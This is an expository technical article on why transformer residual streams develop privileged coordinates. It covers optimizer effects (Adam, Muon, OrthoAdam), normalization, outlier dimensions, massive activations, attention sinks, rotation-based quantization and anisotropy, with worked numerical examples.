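Training can also make a model's axes matter more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The researchers pruned the models to isolate the parts needed for simple tasks. The remaining neurons and residual stream coordinates often corresponded to natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them.

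Requiring most weights to be zero breaks the residual stream's rotational symmetry. Suppose a neuron reads only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0). The rotation from the earlier examples turns these into (0.6, −0.8), so the neuron needs two connections instead of one. In a large model, a random rotation would leave almost no weights at zero. The rotated model would compute the same function, but it would violate the requirement. Training with this requirement therefore privileges the residual stream's coordinates, even where no activation function acts on them.

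Making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces what a model of a given size can do. A post about the work, also titled *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says the models are extremely expensive to train and deploy, and that the method is unlikely ever to be used directly to train frontier models. The method trains a new model from scratch, so it cannot show whether the neurons of an existing model are meaningful. The researchers report only preliminary attempts to use sparse models to explain an ordinary one.

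*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the major results on three language tasks but presents four lines of evidence that the pruning misrepresents how the model works. According to the post, searching only for smaller circuits with better task performance can produce misleading explanations. Pruning may leave neurons that are easy to understand and sufficient for a task, even if the full model does the task in another way.

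## How the optimizer singles out coordinates

With normalization that respects rotations, a transformer's architecture favours no coordinate of the residual stream, yet in trained models a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues investigated this after Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. The main suspected cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights during training.

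The optimizer can single out the stream's coordinates because each has its own row of weights in every matrix that writes to the stream and its own column in every matrix that reads from it. Rotating the stream mixes the rows together and the columns together, so a rule that adjusts each weight separately treats the coordinates differently from the directions between them.

### The same gradient on two sets of axes

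Suppose a neuron writes to two coordinates through two weights, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is (2, 1). Ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the weights by (2, 1). On axes rotated by 45°, along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the gradient is (2.12, −0.71). Gradient descent takes that as its step, which is (2, 1) again on the original axes.

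In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove that applying any rotation R to the weights w rotates the whole path of gradient descent by R. The gradient rotates with the weights, so with learning rate η the rotated run goes from Rw to Rw − ηR∇f(w). This equals R(w − η∇f(w)), the rotated copy of the original run's next point. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, and for SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients.

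Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradients, and v, of its squared gradients. It then moves the weight in proportion to m/√v. On the first step, after a correction for starting both averages at zero, m is the gradient g and v is g². The ratio is then 1 or −1, so Adam keeps only the signs. (It also adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator.)

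For the gradient (2, 1), this gives a step of (1, 1). On the rotated axes, the same gradient is (2.12, −0.71), so the step is (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) on the original axes. The two steps have the same length but point in directions 45° apart. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) derives the general rule that running Adam on rotated axes is the same as rotating each gradient, taking Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate step and rotating the result back.

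Researchers had noticed this dependence before it became an issue in interpretability. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) treats it as a flaw in Adam when optimizing positions in space, and proposes a version in which rotating the problem rotates the updates in the same way.

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. We can write the gradient matrix (averaged over recent steps) as G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal directions and the diagonal matrix Σ gives their strengths. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which sets all the nonzero strengths to 1. If we rotate the stream by R, G becomes RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ and the update becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original update rotated by R. For a matrix with the single column (2, 1), Muon takes the same step, (0.89, 0.45) in the original coordinates, however we rotate the axes.

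A presentation by Xie, Luo and colleagues describes all three rules as steepest descent. Each rule takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps up to a given size, but they measure size differently. Gradient descent uses ordinary length, so in two dimensions the permitted steps fill a disc, which looks the same after any rotation. The sign-only version of Adam uses the largest entry, so the permitted steps fill a square. The best step for (2, 1) is the corner at (1, 1), and rotating the square moves its corners. Muon uses the largest factor by which the update matrix can stretch a vector, which doesn't change under rotation.

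*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a test for whether an update rule that uses only the current gradient matrix G respects rotations. For rotations Q that multiply G on the right, the rule respects all of them exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. Replacing G with GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, so the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. In gradient descent, H is the identity, and for a G of full row rank, Muon's H is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2). A rule that applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of G cannot respect every rotation. Adam still respects reorderings of the coordinates and changes of sign, so its symmetries pick out the coordinate axes much as those of some activation functions do.

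Singh also shows that the dependence matters inside attention heads, where queries and keys can be rotated together without changing what the model computes. He started two copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation. After one step of Adam, they had diverged about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed only by tiny noise. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the heads' attention scores differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the rotated copies diverged only by rounding error.

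Adam's conversion of the gradient (2, 1) into the step (1, 1) shows that its result can depend on the axes. It doesn't explain why a few coordinates become huge, because the step is, if anything, more evenly spread over the coordinates than the gradient was. A full explanation would also have to follow many steps and layers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) splits each step's effect on kurtosis into powers of the learning rate, and finds that the terms beyond the first power drive most of the growth in kurtosis. A description of how the gradient acts on one small step would miss these terms.

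### Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's experiments

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a transformer with 200 million parameters. On a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded their threshold of 6 at least once.

"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first tests whether LayerNorm causes the heavy-tailed activations, using a model trained with RMSNorm instead, with one gain for the whole vector rather than one per coordinate. This model had the same loss as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm's dependence on the axes is not necessary for the heavy tails.

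Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048, because the format has too few digits for 2,049. A network might protect small features from such rounding errors by keeping large ones on separate coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the residual stream and matrices of the trained model that used the replacement norm. The average loss rose from about 3.02, but by much less than it differs between models trained from different random starts. The trained model therefore doesn't need its special coordinates for precision. Rounding could still have mattered during training, when gradients also vary enormously in size.

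So they trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and reversed it when it wrote. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write used a different rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and in both, the stream's own coordinates had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

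With the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers looked at the vectors after rotation, on the axes the layers' weights used. Apart from rounding, this is expected. The layers still share one set of axes, so with a norm that respects rotations, the model is the ordinary one with its stream stored differently. The heavy tails followed the weights' axes, not the axes on which the computer stored and added the stream's values, which is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis.

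In the model with independent rotations, the vectors entering the MLP blocks had only slight tails, mostly in the early layers. An optimizer that adjusts each weight separately would favour different stream directions in each layer of this model, so the layers' effects could not build up on the same few coordinates. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the large coordinates come mainly from many layers acting together on shared axes.

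"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" provisionally attributes the privileged basis to Adam, the strongest remaining candidate among known operations that depend on the axes. The paper argues by elimination and acknowledges that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved. None of its experiments changed the optimizer.

### Replacing Adam

In 2024, two other researchers trained a 12-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, using either Adam or SGD with momentum. They reported that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so the neutral value is 0) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. They took this as conclusive proof that Adam was the primary cause.

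The comparison is strong evidence that the optimizer matters, but Adam and SGD differ in more than their response to rotation. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, so SGD's steps were much less effective. He and colleagues found that lower learning rates also shrink the outliers. A cleaner test would keep Adam and change only its axes.

Kaul and colleagues built an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It gives each set of weights its own fixed random rotation, applies Adam to the rotated gradients, and rotates the resulting step back. The model itself is not rotated, so anything special about its coordinates would have to come from something other than Adam's usual axes.

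They tested it in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that also used a modified softmax. The ordinary softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. The results below are ordinary kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution.

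| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | Ordinary | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | Modified | 380.9 |
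| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Modified | 188.4 |

RMSProp, which is like Adam without the running average of gradients, also gave heavy tails. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than Adam, 25.3 compared with 26.6, so poor training does not explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam reached 26.8 in the same number of steps as Adam. The OrthoAdam result is the best evidence that the axes on which Adam works are a cause of the large coordinates, because OrthoAdam changes those axes and keeps most of Adam's speed.

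The last three rows of the table show that OrthoAdam was not enough by itself. One reason may be that per-coordinate gains make training depend on the axes even with a different optimizer. In a finished model, we can fold the gains into the next matrix, but during training the model has only one adjustable gain for each coordinate. Multiplying by gains of (2, 1) is the same as applying the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1). On axes rotated by 45°, this becomes

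[ 1.5  −0.5 ; −0.5  1.5 ]

which no pair of gains can reproduce. A rotated copy of the network would therefore have no equivalent set of gains to train. Even gradient descent does not respect rotations in such a model.

The role of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain. In a separate run at the same size, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax reduced average kurtosis on tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2, but on the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. Using the modified softmax as well brought these to 7.3 and 10.1. The ordinary softmax can explain why the first token's vector becomes large, because so many heads attend to that token. But it has no preferred stream coordinates, so it can't by itself explain why the large values are concentrated on a few of them.

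In the largest model Kaul and colleagues trained, with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0 and left perplexity almost unchanged. So the large coordinates were not necessary for good predictions.

### Does Adam benefit from the stream's axes?

If Adam depends on the axes, rotating them might slow training. Maes and colleagues tested this by rotating the gradients, applying Adam, and rotating its update back to the original axes. When the rotation mixed all of a model's weights together, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small image transformer. Training speed hardly changed for a ResNet-50 image classifier.

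This is compatible with the finding that transformers with independently rotated layers train as well as ordinary ones, because the rotations are different. No rotation of the stream mixes weights from different layers. Rotating the stream mixes the weights that lead into each neuron of a reading matrix, and Maes and colleagues found that this kind of mixing did not significantly harm training. For GPT-2 it even helped slightly.

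In a matrix that writes to the stream, rotating the stream instead mixes the weights that leave each neuron. Maes and colleagues found that this mixing slowed training somewhat, but less than mixing a whole layer's weights did. Adam therefore appears to exploit some structure in how a network's weights are arranged, but the stream's coordinates seem to contribute little. These experiments measured only training speed, so they don't show which rotations remove large coordinates.

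Some rotations improved on the original axes. GPT-2 trained faster when Maes and colleagues ran Adam along the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix, which they computed every 200 steps. The optimizer SOAP similarly runs AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on axes calculated from the gradients. These axes rotate with the network, so SOAP is less likely than Adam to favour the stream's stored coordinates.

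### Normalization and the optimizer together

He and colleagues tested SOAP's effect on outliers, but they measured kurtosis differently from Elhage and colleagues, so their values are not comparable with those in the table above. They took the root mean square of each coordinate over many inputs, then computed kurtosis across the resulting list without subtracting its mean. This measure ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of dimensions, when one coordinate dominates.

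They also designed a transformer block without the usual normalization. It scales down each block's contribution to the stream and normalizes only the queries and keys inside the attention heads, which keeps training stable. In models with 125 million parameters, trained with the same high learning rate, the results for the four combinations were:

| Block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
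| Without ordinary normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the block or the optimizer greatly reduced the outliers, and changing both almost eliminated them. The effect of normalization also holds in larger models. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with ordinary normalization but peaked below 10 without it, and the losses were about the same. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each block and optimizers that adjust each weight separately.

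He and colleagues also found outliers with a norm that had no learned gains and therefore respected every rotation. This norm gave the highest kurtosis of any they compared. An operation that respects every rotation can't select a coordinate, but it can affect how similar the vectors are to one another, and they found that layers with extreme outliers tended to be those where different tokens had similar vectors.

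Suppose two tokens both have the vector (1, 1). The two coordinates are equally large, so the kurtosis measure is 1. If both tokens have the vector (1.41, 0) instead, it is 2, the maximum in two dimensions. The vectors' lengths and inner product are the same in both cases. High similarity between tokens therefore makes high kurtosis possible, but kurtosis also depends on how the shared direction lies relative to the axes. One plausible account is that normalization encourages a strong shared direction and the optimizer helps to line it up with a few coordinates. He and colleagues derive an exact relation between similarity and kurtosis, but it doesn't prove this account because greater similarity can increase correlations between coordinates instead of kurtosis.

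### What remains after replacing Adam with Muon

If Adam alone were responsible, replacing it with Muon should remove the large coordinates. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They wanted to store models with fewer bits, which is difficult when a few activations are much larger than the rest.

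Park and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm's separate gains with a single gain. Most of their runs kept Adam for the embeddings, including the final matrix that scores the next token, because Muon is slow on such large matrices. They then added a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the stream at each end of the model. These added matrices can spread any large values from the embeddings over many coordinates, and they can be merged into the embeddings after training.

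| Optimizer for most weights | Optimizer for embeddings | Single gain | Added embedding matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Using Muon for everything except the embeddings reduced excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings too brought the total reduction to 80%, so the Adam-trained embeddings accounted for a large part of the effect. But excess kurtosis was still 361, far above the neutral value of 0. Adam no longer trained the embeddings or most of the other weights in that run, so something else must have favoured certain coordinates. The per-coordinate gains are the obvious candidate, because replacing them with a single gain cut excess kurtosis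 from 1,575 to 67 even while Adam still trained the embeddings.

These results show that Adam is not the only cause of large coordinates, but they don't rule it out as a cause. Elhage and colleagues still found large coordinates after removing LayerNorm's separate gains, because Adam remained. Park and colleagues still found them after removing Adam, but they had kept the separate gains. Each experiment removed one likely cause and kept another, so neither shows that the one it removed has no effect.

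Park and colleagues' comparison also lacks two useful runs. One would use Adam with both architectural changes, to show whether replacing Adam was necessary for the near-zero result. The other would use a single gain with Muon throughout, to show whether the gains explain the remaining 361.

The near-zero result held when they trained the model with all three changes on a trillion tokens. In the shorter runs, before any reduction in precision, this model averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. As in the experiments with OrthoAdam, removing the special coordinates barely reduced performance.

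The evidence for Muon is more mixed in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher on ARC-e, a set of easy science questions. A rotation-respecting optimizer treats all directions alike, so there is no reason to expect it to remove special coordinates that a model already has when distillation begins.

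Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon called MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025. Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5, released the same year, with Muon except for the embeddings, biases and RMSNorm gains. This setup resembles the second row of the table, where excess kurtosis was 1,575. GLM-4.5's value could be much lower because the models differ in many other ways, but a developer's use of Muon is not enough to show that a model's coordinates are arbitrary. Both developers have released their models' weights, so researchers can measure the coordinates directly.

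## What outlier dimensions and anisotropy show

Researchers often cite two properties of trained language models as evidence of special directions. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose activations are far larger than those of other coordinates on many inputs. Anisotropy means that activation vectors spread unequally in different directions. Only outlier dimensions depend on the coordinates in which activations are stored, and neither property implies the other.

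Consider a cloud of vectors in the plane with variance 9 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. Its covariance matrix is diag(9, 1). Rotating the cloud by 45° changes the matrix to

[ 5  4 ; 4  5 ]

Both coordinates now have variance 5, so neither stands out. But the cloud is as stretched as before, with variance 9 along one diagonal and 1 along the other.

Conversely, suppose two independent coordinates are each zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise equal to √10 or −√10, with equal probability. Each has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, so the variance is 1 in every direction and the cloud is isotropic by this measure. Yet about 95% of its nonzero vectors lie exactly on one of the two axes, so the axes are easy to see in a plot.

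### Coordinates that are large on most tokens

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found outlier dimensions by looking at weights. BERT normalizes the residual stream itself, so the gains and biases of its LayerNorm directly affect the size of each coordinate. A coordinate counted as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381, met this criterion.

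Setting the gains and biases of these two coordinates to zero in every layer raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a related model, removing a single outlier dimension raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

The positions of the outliers seem to be accidental. Two published versions of BERT-base with the same configuration had outliers at different positions and with different signs. Training can therefore favour the coordinate axes as a set without favouring any particular one.

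In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked at activations instead. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values per sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero increased perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

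Dettmers and colleagues chose these criteria partly for practical reasons. They wanted to quantize models, meaning to store and multiply their numbers with fewer bits, and found that quantization no longer reduced accuracy once they kept coordinates with values of 6 or more in 16 bits. They chose the 25% cutoff so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier. The number of outlier dimensions in a model therefore depends on the thresholds the analyst chooses.

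Whether outliers seem to appear suddenly also depends on the measure used to compare models. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same models by perplexity instead of parameter count, the increase was smooth.

### Large values on a few tokens

An outlier dimension is large on many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described a different phenomenon, in which single values are very large on only a few tokens. They defined a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only on the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743.

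Sun and colleagues also applied the earlier criteria for outlier dimensions to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none with massive activations. The two phenomena can overlap in other models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B has massive activations on the first token and is also consistently large on most others.

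The two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B average −1,277.5 and −787.8. Together they form a vector about 1,501 units long, about 32° from the nearer coordinate axis. The one special direction here is therefore not a coordinate axis, but it is still closely related to the axes because it involves only two coordinates, while a random direction would spread over thousands.

Setting these two values to zero raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their averages left it at 4.88. The model therefore depends on the values being large but not on their small differences between inputs, so they work like a bias. The experiments on outlier dimensions also set values to zero, so the resulting damage could come from losing information about the input or just from losing a constant that later layers depend on.

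Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, they come from an early MLP block whose output on an affected coordinate is roughly

λ(s · h)²

Here h is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction of length 1, and λ is a large constant. The affected coordinates have nearly the same s but different values of λ, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. Late blocks write values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

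The first token usually triggers this process because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map moves its vector towards s. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

The trigger for massive activations might also be close to a coordinate axis. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a single coordinate of the block's input, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether these activations appear. If this holds generally, training has aligned both the trigger and the activations with a few stored coordinates.

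### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains the link through normalization. For example, the vectors (1,000, −600, 1, 2) and (1,000, −600, −3, 1) both become approximately (1.71, −1.03, 0, 0) after RMSNorm. Attention heads therefore receive almost the same input from every token with massive activations and can learn to attend to that input by default.

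Neither phenomenon requires the other, though. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the following results for models with 7 billion parameters, where the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are:

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block, as usual | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
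| After each block, and on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replaced by DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

DynamicTanh applies a scaled tanh to each coordinate separately. All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest activations without making predictions worse, but attention sinks remained. Park and colleagues also found attention sinks in their model with almost no outliers.

The evidence is mixed on whether removing attention sinks also removes massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) cites a result in which adding 1 to the softmax's denominator removed attention sinks but left massive activations in place. The gpt-oss models instead have a learned term in the denominator, and Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens in these models. They still found coordinates that were large on most tokens.

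### Features, working parts or by-products

A coordinate that has nearly the same value on every input cannot represent a property that varies between inputs, so it is a poor candidate for a feature. Massive activations come closer to being features because they distinguish the first token, and in some models punctuation, from the rest of the text, but they carry little information for their size.

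Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions control the size of the other coordinates. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 9) into about (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96), so the large fourth coordinate shrinks the other three. The model can then multiply the fourth coordinate by a tiny gain, leaving it with almost no direct effect. In one of their models, the gain for the main outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1.

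To test this, they limited the size of activations during training. With a limit of 100, an ordinary model failed to train. They then added a learned gate to attention, which reduces attention sinks and massive activations. With this gate, the model could train with a limit of 10, though its loss rose by 0.003. Adding a second gate after each normalization gave the model another way to rescale its activations. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell by 0.006.

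These results suggest that ordinary models use outliers for rescaling but don't need them if they have another way to rescale. The rescaling doesn't require a coordinate axis, because under RMSNorm a large component in any direction would shrink the others just as much. However, having a separate gain for each coordinate makes it easy to suppress a component that lies on one coordinate.

The DynamicTanh results seem to conflict. Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh increased the loss by 0.259, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model above did slightly better with it. The learning rates may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues could train the basic DynamicTanh model only at a learning rate of 0.0005, and compared it with an ordinary model trained at 0.0043. The baseline in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* used 0.0003. Perhaps outliers help mainly when the learning rate is high.

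Outlier dimensions may also help the model reproduce word frequencies. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that outlier dimensions in the last layer add a constant amount to the scores of frequent tokens. Suppose one coordinate is always 20, and its entry in the final matrix is 0.1 for "the" and 0 for "teapot". It then adds 2 to the score of "the", which multiplies the probability of "the" relative to "teapot" by about 7.4. Because the coordinate is constant, it represents nothing about the particular text.

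Residual connections may help preserve outliers once they exist. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) start from a simplified case with d independent coordinates, each with excess kurtosis γ. If a matrix mixes them evenly, each output has excess kurtosis of about γ/d, because an average of many independent values is close to Gaussian. A skip connection adds the original coordinate back. If the original and the mixture are independent and have equal variance, the excess kurtosis of their sum is about γ/4, however large d is.

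This calculation shows how outliers can survive a layer, but not how they begin. Ji and colleagues found that activations stayed nearly Gaussian in models trained without residual connections, provided the models used both suitable starting weights and an optimizer that works on whole matrices. These models were slightly less accurate at full precision but lost less accuracy when quantized. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a different change to the residual connections instead produced larger outliers and stronger sinks.

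Most outliers appear to be by-products of how models were built and trained, but the trained models do use them. Kovaleva and colleagues' results on BERT are consistent with this. Disabling both outlier dimensions after fine-tuning lowered scores on some tasks by more than 30 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only about 1 point on average, because the rest of the model could adapt.

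### Rotating the outliers away

Outliers make quantization difficult because one large value can use up most of the available range. Suppose we store the vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4) in 4 bits, with each entry represented by a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a shared step size. The largest entry requires a step size of 2, so the other three round to zero. The stored vector is (14, 0, 0, 0), with a total squared error of 1.16.

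Now rotate the vector with this matrix before rounding:

R = ½ [ 1  1  1  1 ; 1  −1  1  −1 ; 1  1  −1  −1 ; 1  −1  −1  1 ]

The result is (7.3, 6.1, 7.5, 7.1), which needs steps of only about 1.07. Rounding it and rotating back gives approximately (14.46, 0.54, −0.54, 0.54). The small entries stay nonzero and have the right signs, and the squared error falls to 0.31.

Two methods from 2024, QuaRot and SpinQuant, apply this idea to trained language models. QuaRot uses randomized Hadamard matrices, which are matrices like R whose entries all have the same magnitude. SpinQuant learns some of its rotations, because some rotations work better than others. Both methods fold in the normalization gains and then apply a single rotation to the whole residual stream, so the model still computes exactly the same function.

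One can also rotate an MLP block's neurons after the activation function and include the reverse rotation in the output matrix. Park and colleagues tested this in models quantized to 4 bits throughout. For a model trained mostly with Muon, the rotation raised the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 38.4, close to the model's score of 41.5 before quantization. For a model trained with Adam, the score rose only from 26.8 to 26.9. The two models had similar excess kurtosis, so this measure alone doesn't predict how much a rotation will help.

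These methods succeed, which confirms that a finished model can work without its outliers lying on particular stored coordinates. But the model still depends on the large component, which rotation only spreads over many coordinates. Setting that component to zero would damage the rotated model just as it damages the original.

The rotation also does not show that the original axes were arbitrary, because it would leave the function unchanged even if training had put every feature on its own coordinate.

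Quantization depends on the axes because it rounds each coordinate separately. This rounding breaks the exact symmetry, so a change of basis can improve the quantized model's performance. Quantization benefits from axes that spread large values evenly, whereas someone interpreting the model might prefer each large value to lie on a single axis.

### Anisotropy and cosine similarity

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. He found a high average in several language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had nearly parallel vectors.

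Ethayarajh's measure, average cosine similarity, mainly detects whether the vectors share a large common component, not whether their variance is unequal across directions. A round cloud with variance 1 in each direction, centered at (10, 0), has an average cosine of about 0.99. A cloud with covariance diag(9, 1) that is centered at the origin and symmetric around it has an average cosine of zero.

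Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out which coordinates produce the similarity. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_dv_d) / (|u| |v|)

For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of about 0.99, and all of it comes from the first coordinate. Without that coordinate, they would be perpendicular. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed about 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%.

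These coordinates also determined which pairs of words seemed similar. In the next-to-last layer of BERT, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most and recalculated the cosines. The new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones.

However, setting the coordinates that dominated the cosine to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet changed the models' predictions very little. Kovaleva and colleagues found severe damage in *BERT Busters*, but they removed a coordinate from every layer, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed it from one late layer at a time. When Kovaleva and colleagues changed only BERT's last layer, they also found little damage.

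Timkey and van Schijndel then standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In almost all layers, this made cosine similarity agree better with people's judgments of word similarity, which the earlier cosines had obscured. Standardization depends on the choice of coordinates, because dividing each one by its standard deviation gives a different result after a rotation. Subtracting the mean vector alone does not depend on the coordinates, and it also helped in most models, although not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

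Researchers disagree about whether transformers have to be anisotropic. In 2024, Nathan Godey and colleagues argued that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. They found it in models of speech and images too, which counts against the earlier explanation that rare words cause it. Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer replied the same year that the larger Pythia language models are close to isotropic. If their measurements are right, the transformer architecture doesn't make anisotropy inevitable, although self-attention may still encourage it.

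### Principal components as a basis

If activations are anisotropic, their principal components are an obvious candidate for a privileged basis. The first is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. In the rotated example at the start of this section, the principal components are the two diagonals, with variances 9 and 1. They rotate with the data, so they meet the definition of statistical privilege, but they depend on two further choices.

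The choice of dataset can affect the first principal component. Suppose a sample contains 4,096 tokens from LLaMA2-13B, and only the first has the massive activations described earlier. That token alone would add about 550 to the variance along their shared direction, while the median magnitude of a coordinate is 0.4. The first principal component would probably point almost exactly along that direction. Leaving out that token could therefore change the component's direction completely, without any change to the model.

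The other choice is the metric, which defines lengths and angles. With covariance diag(9, 1), the first axis is the leading principal component. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4, its variance becomes 16, and the second axis becomes the leading component. Any cloud of points that varies in every direction can be stretched so that its variance is equal in all directions. RMSNorm provides a natural metric for the residual stream, but the choice is less clear for the final token scores.

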